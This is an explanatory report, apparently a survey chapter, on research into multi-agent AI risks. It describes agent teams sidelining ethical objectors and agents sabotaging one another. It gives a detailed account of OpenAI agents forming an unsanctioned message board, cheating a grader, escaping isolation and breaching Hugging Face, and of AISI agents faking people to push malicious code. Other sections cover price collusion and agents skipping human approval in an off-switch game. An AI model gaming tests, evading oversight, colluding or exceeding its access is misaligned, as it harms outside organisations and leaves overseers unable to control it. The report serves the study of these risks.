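The graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To check, the researchers asked people to judge what would happen if a company carried out each of 74 proposals, without telling them whether a team or a single agent had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, a smaller gap than the model graders' 0.85 and 0.42 for the same proposals, but still a large one. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts in ethics.

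The software teams made similar trade-offs. In one run of the news task, the single agent recommended 50 articles, which drew 2.7 million views, and 20% of them were misinformation. The team's list drew 4.1 million views, and 88% of it was misinformation. Both exceeded the 5% limit in the instructions. One agent on the team wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. This may have been a mix-up rather than a decision to put views before truth, since that ordering would make sense in a list for fact-checkers.

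### How a team loses an objection

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two main reasons the teams behaved worse. The first is that the overall constraint gets lost when work is split into narrow subtasks. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that only projected revenues or searched the web did their part without considering what it was for. A single agent always saw the whole request. In 30 of 50 single-agent runs of the news task, the software combined a language model's judgment with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. In 37 of 50 team runs, it relied on a language model alone.

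The second cause is that teams work around agents that object. In the consultancy, agents focused on their own subtasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then left the senders out of later emails. The remaining agents kept exchanging contributions, so the agent writing the proposal usually had enough material to finish it. Other agents objected more mildly, adding a caveat or a compliance plan to a proposal that a single agent would have turned down.

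The effect of a refusal depends on how the team works. Suppose each of five agents would refuse a request half the time, independently of the others. If the willing agents can always carry on, the team refuses only when all five do, which is about 3% of the time. If one refusal stops the work, the team refuses about 97% of the time. Copies of one model would tend to refuse together, which would bring both figures closer to 50%, but the same five agents could still be much safer or much less safe than one.

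Shen and colleagues say that simple fixes based on review did not close the gap. They give no figures for those fixes, but the transcripts suggest why review might fail. The coding agents already had to approve one another's work, but they tended to run the existing tests and approve the change without comparing it with their own part. In one run, an agent wrote an evaluation script that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced ranking method, but it approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suspect that each agent assumes ethics is someone else's responsibility.

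These explanations come from reading transcripts, and no experiment has separated the two causes. One experiment could repeat the ethical constraint in every subtask, and another could give one agent the power to stop a proposal. Shen and colleagues leave monitoring agents and organisation-wide constraints to future work.

Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* reports a similar difference from a small independent experiment. A team of agents drifted into keeping false shared records, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. The author suspects this happened because agents stick to their own accounts of events and don't look beyond their job descriptions, and suggests making one agent responsible for the shared record.

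### The gap depends on the model

Shen and colleagues tested five models. The most informative comparison is between Claude Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows how far teams scored above or below single agents on scales from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
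| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

A better-behaved model can narrow the ethics gap between teams and single agents in some kinds of work but not in others. In the consultancy and the sepsis task, the newer model nearly closed the gap, but the teams also lost nearly all of their business advantage over single agents. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

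Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's models did not show the same pattern. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5 Mini teams often did worse than single agents on business too, because the agents failed to send emails or formatted them incorrectly. OpenAI did not train either model on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published standard. By that standard, single agents and teams differed in only some scenarios.

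Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without. The team's structure had only slight effects, while the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a clear one. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, concludes from the study that only the choice of underlying model meaningfully improved ethics. But none of the arrangements Shen and colleagues describe let an objecting agent stop the work, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from giving agents that power.

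An earlier workshop version was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The later title changed "are" to "can be", which fits the results better. Shen and colleagues say other kinds of work or team designs might make teams behave better than single agents. They also note that enforcement actions are a noisy measure of wrongdoing, because they depend on politics and an agency's resources as well as the harm done. All five models date from 2025. The study is good evidence that tests of a single agent can miss serious problems in a team, but it is a poor guide to how often current teams have them.

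### When waiting for approval stops paying

Developers also want each agent to be corrigible, which means that it lets people oversee it and stop it. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether a team of corrigible agents is corrigible too. They start from an older model in which a single agent is considering an action and isn't sure how much its human overseer would value the result.

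The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. It believes that the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The person knows the true value but sometimes makes the wrong choice, and β measures how often. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected value waits exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 4/2 = 2. An agent that expects the action to be worth 1.5 waits for approval, one that expects 3 acts without asking, and one that expects −3 switches itself off. If the agent becomes more certain and σ falls to 1, the limit drops to 0.5, and the agent that expects 1.5 also acts without asking. If σ stays at 2 but the person is less reliable, with β = 2, the limit is 1. In this model, agents defer because they are unsure and because the person knows more than they do.

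When a second agent joins, let u₁ be the value of the first agent's action alone and u₂ the value of the second's. If the two values simply add, the joint value is u₁ + u₂, so whatever the second agent does adds the same expected amount to each of the first agent's three options. The first agent's best option therefore stays the same, and if it would wait alone, it also waits in the team. The proof works for any number of agents.

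When the effects interact, the outcome depends on what the first agent's action adds to the second's. If f is the joint result, this marginal contribution is

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

The agent waits only if z passes the same test that u₁ had to pass before.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a firm considering two advertising campaigns. Each agent controls one campaign and can launch it, wait for the marketing manager's decision, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. Alone, either agent would wait, because 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5.

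Each cell of the next table gives the result the first agent expects, followed by the one the second agent expects.

| | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent scraps its campaign, the first prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. If the second agent waits or launches, the first prefers to launch. When the second agent launches, the first one's marginal contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, which has an average of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit in the formula is then only 0.16, so the first agent no longer waits. The second agent's best reply is to launch as well, and both campaigns go ahead without the manager's approval.

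Both agents expect to do better if both wait (0.39 and 0.40) than if both launch (−0.10 and 0.10). But if an agent waits, the manager could run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money, so each launches to prevent that.

The numbers in this example are very close to the limit, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for many other ways of combining two effects, and they describe simple addition as the fragile special case. Their agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs. Communication might help or make things worse. Actual language models may not weigh expected values like this at all. The game also lets an agent launch without the manager's approval, which software can prevent by holding every launch until the manager approves it. The result is therefore mainly a reason not to rely on the agents' own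 willingness to wait.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The two advertising agents shared the goal of making money for the same firm. In an experiment from its August 2026 study, Anthropic instead gave agents instructions that could not all succeed. Three copies of the same Claude model had access to a machine running a Python program. One was told to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At the start, none had any information about the others. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

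None of the instructions was harmful, but with every model the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept finding and killing rival programs. Some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog would leave it alone.

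Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to settle the conflict.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved, while 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of these truces, agents apologised in notes or in the descriptions of their code changes, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in.

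The 98% figure covers only how episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this. On a live system, customers might have noticed before the reversal. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly.

A truce also doesn't mean that people got what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although a person should probably have decided which language to use.

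A competent orchestrator would not give its agents three incompatible assignments, but agents working for different employees could easily receive them. Testing one of these agents alone on the same task would not reveal the problem, because there would be no other agents for it to sabotage.

### When agents follow the majority

Other agents' opinions can also lead an agent to abandon a position it would take alone. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics ranging from immigration policy to cats versus dogs. In a typical run, 50 agents each held one of two opinions. At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw the others' current opinions and stated which opinion it supported. The agents gave no reasons and had no memory of earlier steps.

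A single curve fits nearly all the results. Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. The chance that an agent chooses A is then

P(A) = ½ · (1 + tanh[c · (m + h)])

Here h is the model's own leaning towards A, c is the strength of its pull towards the majority, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If h = 0.1 and c = 2, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only about 6% of the time when 90% of the group supports B. A group that starts evenly split will usually settle on A, but one that starts with a large majority for B can stay there for a very long time, with about 96% supporting B. With c = 2, a group can stay with B in this way whenever h is below about 0.27.

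By this measure, groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck against their own leaning on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. The strength of the leaning matters a good deal. Gemma agents always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting majority. They also leaned towards classifying people by gender self-identification rather than biological sex, but nearly every group that began with 90% of its agents favouring biological sex stayed on that side.

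Some groups also kept a changed opinion after the outside influence was gone. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. On the question of gender and sex, the group switched sides and did not switch back, but on renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. In the most vulnerable cases, adding fewer than 10% permanently changed a group's opinion.

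De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned only because they hold the opposite of what they would choose from an even start, which is harmless when the result is an unexpected preference for dogs. The agents also saw only a list of opinions, without the evidence or instructions that a working team would have, and the models were small or old. Still, the experiment shows that an agent's answer when alone can be a poor guide to its answer among other agents. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face suggests that the same can be true of agents' actions. Anderson reports that one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

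It isn't clear whether better models will conform less. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, and the researchers expect the problem to grow. But in Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, the strongest model was by far the best at letting one agent's evidence overturn a shared view. The results may differ because Anthropic's task gave the agents facts to argue about.

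How a team behaves also depends on its size. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, find that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects don't change in proportion to the number of agents. A developer who has tested five agents together therefore can't assume that 50 will behave the same way.

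## When agents coordinate without being asked to

In the experiments on conformity and team ethics, researchers put the agents together. In 2026, agents whose operators meant them to work alone found one another and began to cooperate. This coordination was unsanctioned, meaning the operators neither asked for it nor allowed it. The largest known case began inside OpenAI and ended with an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

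Most of what is public about the case comes from a technical report by OpenAI and from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who studied about 1,300 of the agents' traces. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### From one note to 70,000 messages

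On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" in an internal store of software packages that many agents used. By the next day, other agents had come across notes like this one and were adding their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared login details for the store so they could install software, and had not expected them to use it to write to each other.

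OpenAI's staff saw several signs of this. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the store unavailable, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator access to it.

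OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages. It also fixed the weaknesses it had found, then restarted its tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know there was a message board or understand why it mattered that agents were writing to one another. The repairs fixed software faults but did not remove the models' tendency to look for other agents, and within a day of the restart agents were exchanging messages again.

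ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, each supposedly isolated. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They got around their isolation by exploiting weaknesses in their shared store, and some reached the internet from there.

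Most of these agents were trying to get a passing score on a task they couldn't solve. They soon found a way to get the required answers by cheating. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject such answers. OpenAI used no such grader. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) points out that an early agent passed on this mistake along with its findings, and that later agents accepted it. As a result, much of the work that followed was an attempt to get past the grader.

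That work led the agents to attack Hugging Face, because they hoped the company's private data would show how the grader worked. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

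Early on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, after a new alert about activity inside its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

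### Why the agents went looking for each other

The clearest cause is that the agents couldn't solve many of the tasks. OpenAI says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. The test's creators had estimated that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the way the instructions require.

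An agent that gave up quickly would have failed the task and done no harm. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to explore its surroundings and end up on the message board. Persistence also makes agents useful on long, messy jobs, so developers can't simply train it away.

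The third cause, according to OpenAI, is how it trains models to work in teams. Its models learn to start subagents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and the training rewarded the result. OpenAI believes the models had generalised from the lesson that working with other agents helps. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

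Training had rewarded other kinds of cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Such rewards taught models to look for workarounds when a task was blocked.

The figures on unsolved tasks are strong evidence, because they compare tasks within the same test. The explanation based on the collaboration tool is more tentative, because OpenAI reached it by reading old traces and has not reported training a similar model without the tool to see whether the behaviour disappears. The model had also been in training while the earlier message board existed, so it may have learned about improvised channels directly.

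### What the group added

The board gave each agent the results of hundreds of others. Over the week, agents posted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and about 19,000 questions or requests. They also built tools that others could use. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

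One agent became an orchestrator without anyone appointing it. On 9 July, a new agent discovered that it had the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. The older agent gave it a file of its findings. The new agent then divided the search for ways to cheat into separate projects and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of whom passed on parts of the work. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

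The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. Any of them could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop an action. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not answer. Another agent had a copy, so it announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then restored the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second. But the rules often failed. One agent invited vetoes on a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds, and went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work, and some confidently spread theories that later evidence disproved.

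Some agents even risked their own tasks to find things out for the rest. One agreed to try something that might crash its environment for good, announced the attempt and never reported back. The others posted warnings not to repeat it. Coordinators assigned agents to recruit volunteers whose budgets were nearly spent, and some recruiters pressured them. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, another agent told it to keep its promise, saying that the volunteer's score was already lost and the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

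Many volunteers believed that the imaginary grader had already disqualified them, so they thought they had little to lose. But the agent that invented one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Still, agents regularly shared discoveries that could not help their own task, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents free-riding on the others' work.

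Self-interest and loyalty to the group are also hard to separate in the attack. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail.

The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another avoided actions that could disrupt Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. In another case, an agent asked the message board whether it could email a researcher to request a dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, meaning an attempt to manipulate a person into giving access, and the first agent obeyed, though the attack itself went on. In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied, by contrast, teams worked around agents that objected. Across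 all the traces, agents considered alerting a person in only three to six cases, and none did.

It isn't clear how much worse the group made its members behave. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but these agents weren't representative of all the agents in the test. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. In May, a single agent searching for a missing file had already used someone's exposed Hugging Face login. The group may mainly have given agents already willing to break rules far more skill, access and reach.

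In Anthropic's search for security flaws, cooperating agents were no more efficient per token than independent ones when both searched the same code. Anderson expects cooperation to help more in a real attack, because many agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent can tell another exactly which weakness to look for. The speed of the Hugging Face attack fits that view.

### How much carries over to ordinary use

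OpenAI had switched off several safeguards because the test was meant to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often agents break into systems outside their task. The rate can be less than 1% as high with the instructions and supporting software from its commercial coding product as with the simpler instructions it uses for research. The product can also have a second model review risky actions before they happen. In OpenAI's trials, that reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

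These results are preliminary, and they cover agents one run at a time. The number of large groups might fall much more than the rate for single agents, because an agent that posts a request is less likely to get an answer when few others are looking. But a group can start with a single message, and a company may run very many agents. The safeguards also don't help when developers turn them off, as they did here. On 19 July, agents on a different unreleased OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

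A smaller case shows that unsanctioned coordination is not limited to one company's models. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

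In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts.

The task was difficult, as it was at OpenAI, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that the people they were dealing with were real.

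The coordination AISI found was minor compared with the message board, but it weakens any explanation that depends entirely on OpenAI's training. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably also trains models to work as subagents. If subagent training is the main cause, developers have something specific to change. He would be more worried if models had learned to find other agents as a general strategy for succeeding.

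### Coordination without a private channel

Agents that can see the effects of each other's actions may not need messages to coordinate, so the obvious remedy of cutting off communication may not work. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit.

In the standard theory of such markets, competition drives the price down almost to cost. Suppose four sellers buy at $10, sell at $14, and share 100 customers equally, so each makes $100. A seller that cuts its price by one cent gets all 100 customers and makes $399, so the others have to cut theirs too. The sellers can avoid this only if each trusts the rest not to undercut it.

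When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they colluded. In the first round, one agent said that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny.

Anthropic also counts this as collusion. Identical prices alone are weak evidence, because sellers that compete fully also end up with the same price. The sign of collusion is a price that stays well above cost. But the result is plausible, since copies of one model tend to reason alike, and each can expect the others to respond as it would. This similarity can also ruin cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than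 if both do, Anthropic's agents all betrayed one another at the same time and lost most of the benefit of cooperating.

A marketplace can't work without showing customers prices, so it can't remove prices as a channel between agents. Even if an operator separates the agents' messages and files, they may still coordinate through any shared environment they can observe and change.

### Turning together without a hidden goal

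Researchers had warned of such problems. Anderson recalls that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) predicted that a group of agents could acquire dangerous abilities or aims that no member has alone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) proposed a new field to study threats that arise when agents interact, directly or through a shared environment.

Anderson argues that many AI agents could turn harmful together without having a hidden harmful goal. A situation such as an impossible task might lead one copy of a model to misbehave, and other copies in the same situation would probably do the same. The usual picture of an AI catastrophe instead involves a model that keeps a hidden harmful goal in every situation and acts on it when it has a chance to succeed.

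Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each misbehaves on one day in 1,000. If they do so independently, about one agent misbehaves each day, and staff can learn to catch it. If they always misbehave together, none do on 999 days out of 1,000, and all of them do on the remaining day. The average number of misbehaving agents per day is the same, but years of safe operation would give staff little warning of the day when all the agents misbehave.

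Anderson describes two ways this could happen. One agent might pass a harmful idea or habit to others, or many agents might come across the same trigger, such as a passage in a shared codebase or on a popular website. Developers who argue that a model is safe because tests found no lasting hidden goal would have overlooked both. Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than a planned revolt by agents that share a secret goal, but believes AI companies underestimate them.

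The OpenAI incident offers some support. As far as anyone has found, the agents had no goal beyond their test scores and helping one another. Yet on 11 July, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. But these agents had already been cheating for up to three days, so mostly they changed their target. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test also never joined the board, though many may not have found it.

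Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, worries in *Import AI 471* that AI systems both coordinate better than people and move much faster. The incident clearly shows the speed, but the case for better coordination is weaker, given the overwritten files, the 40-second veto and the false belief about the grader. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, links the more dramatic reactions to a long tradition of stories about superintelligent AI escaping human control.

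### Whether groups become more ambitious

Anderson also expects rogue groups to have more ambitious aims than the agents that form them. The argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how swarms of agents might indirectly lead to an AI takeover. An agent with an ambitious aim needs computing power, access and help, so it has more reason to recruit others than an agent with a modest aim, which can often succeed alone. If members of a group occasionally pick up new aims, ambitious aims should spread further for the same reason. If developers keep shutting groups down, those that last will tend to be the most persistent and best hidden.

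OpenAI's agents did look for others when they were stuck, as this argument predicts. But they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and their aim was very modest. The group kept to that aim, as Anderson acknowledges. The agent that had organised much of the cheating lost interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to its own task, and the attack slowed partly because it was revealing nothing useful about the grader.

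The group's methods expanded much more than its aim. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 showed interest in gaining shared infrastructure or login details more broadly, and many had no clear idea how the attack would raise their scores. The narrow aim therefore did little to protect the company that stood in the way. Most of the board's leading agents also stopped when it was only about three days old, so new aims had little time to emerge. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

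After OpenAI erased the first message board, agents rebuilt it, which Anderson sees as a sign of selection. This is only weak support, because the agent that started the main July board did not know about earlier ones. No group had survived by hiding, but a habit may have survived in the model if the earlier boards helped agents earn rewards during training. Preventing that would require finding such episodes before they shape the next version of a model.

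### How easily harmful aims spread

If one agent could easily convert others to a harmful aim, the argument for ambitious groups would be much stronger. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses* by putting six agents on a shared coding project and giving one of them an idea and an instruction to spread it. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. An agent counted as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end.

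Harmless ideas spread among agents running on nearly all the models. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In the Gemini groups, some agents stopped their work and wrote scripts to keep the idea going, though agents sent commands to the surrounding cloud system in only one of 20 trials. Ideas spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the message on.

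In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and then lost everything except their files. If each meeting passes an idea on with probability p, the idea tends to keep spreading when

p × k > 1

where k is the number of new agents each converted agent meets. At 20%, for example, it has to meet more than five. Some ideas lasted through ten such steps, but many changed on the way. A demand for AI rights became a vague promise to treat other minds as real, and a belief in American dominance became a note about the type of computer the agents ran on.

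A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to messages carrying misaligned aims, even though an automated search had optimized those messages to be as contagious as possible. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. This result is the best evidence against the idea that misaligned aims will spread rapidly through groups of agents.

A later study, *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), is less reassuring. It tested whether a misaligned agent passes its misalignment to later sessions. This happened with every model tested, and in 164 of 200 combinations of model and scenario. When the first agent received bad values but no explicit goal, 18% of runs still led to misaligned actions, ranging from 4% to 62% across models. The study concludes that auditing or switching off an agent's memory is not enough to stop the spread.

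Both studies found that more harmful aims spread less readily. In the later one, when the first agent had an explicit goal, the more harmful aims carried over in 48% of runs, compared with 68% for merely undesirable ones. But researchers made the first agent misaligned in both studies, so neither shows how often such aims arise on their own. Anderson suggests that the artificial ideas may have been easy to stop partly because realistic ones are hard to simulate. He also points to work by Weckbecker and colleagues on influence that passes through subtle associations in ordinary text, which would be much harder to filter out.

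OpenAI's agents found help on the message board with a problem they already had, so they did not need to adopt a new ideology. An agent warned about contagious ideas might not recognize such help as a contagious idea. A closer test would give agents impossible tasks, put useful but forbidden help on a channel they could find, and measure how many used it with and without a warning.

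## What human oversight can still see and stop

Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue. Besides noticing problems, a supervisor has to understand the plan, approve or refuse risky actions, and stop the work in time. With one agent, a person can do all of this by following a single trace. If that agent starts ten subagents, the person has eleven traces to follow at once, and much of the plan is in assignments that they may never read.

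### How many agents one person can watch

Researchers asked a similar question about robots more than 20 years ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper on drone operators, defines this as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a set level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back up. The number of robots one person can supervise is then

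number supervised = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and each check takes 5 minutes, one person can supervise 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents. While the first works unattended, the person has time to check the other six.

Seven is a rough guide because the formula assumes that the robots are similar and work independently. Simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* showed that the limit also depends on how much the two times vary and which robot the person attends to first. In these simulations, the limit was never lower than the formula's estimate.

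If each of the seven agents starts ten subagents, the person has 77 agents to check. Spending five minutes on each would take almost six and a half hours. To keep checking every agent once every 35 minutes, the person could spend only about 27 seconds on each.

That is too little time to read much. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about 5. Even if ten subagents each wrote only a tenth of the time, a person would need more than three hours to read half an hour of their output.

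Checking only the orchestrators brings the number back to seven, but the person then sees only what the subagents reported. In the supplier job, the manager would read that supplier 12 complies, and checking more often would not reveal the third plant.

It also means relying on an orchestrator that may manage its subagents badly. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes two attempts to rebuild an existing program. In one, Kimi Code started 17 subagents to study how the program behaved and none to write the new version. In the other, Claude Code's subagents kept investigating until the deadline, when the system stopped the unfinished ones before they returned their results. The main agent was left with code that would not build. Both teams would have looked busy to someone who only glanced at them.

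Subagents can also change the times in the formula. An orchestrator with ten subagents gets more done in half an hour, so a mistake can do more damage before the next check, and each check has more to cover. If the safe interval between checks fell to 15 minutes and each check took 10, one person could supervise only two such teams.

### How people supervise agents in practice

In practice, people supervise only a few agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at their own organisation, and eight of them usually ran three coding sessions at a time. They sometimes didn't notice when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and they lost track of which session was doing what. These were mostly separate sessions that a person had started, which should be easier to follow than a tree of subagents.

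Better displays help people keep up with agents, but a dashboard can show that an agent has finished without making its work easier to judge. Long and colleagues built a planning tool, a log and a dashboard, and tested them with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With the tools, participants completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at once during their busiest moments. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

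Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent, watched the agent run and reviewed the result. Because reviewing the code was difficult, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky even in software, and the supplier report has no tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening.

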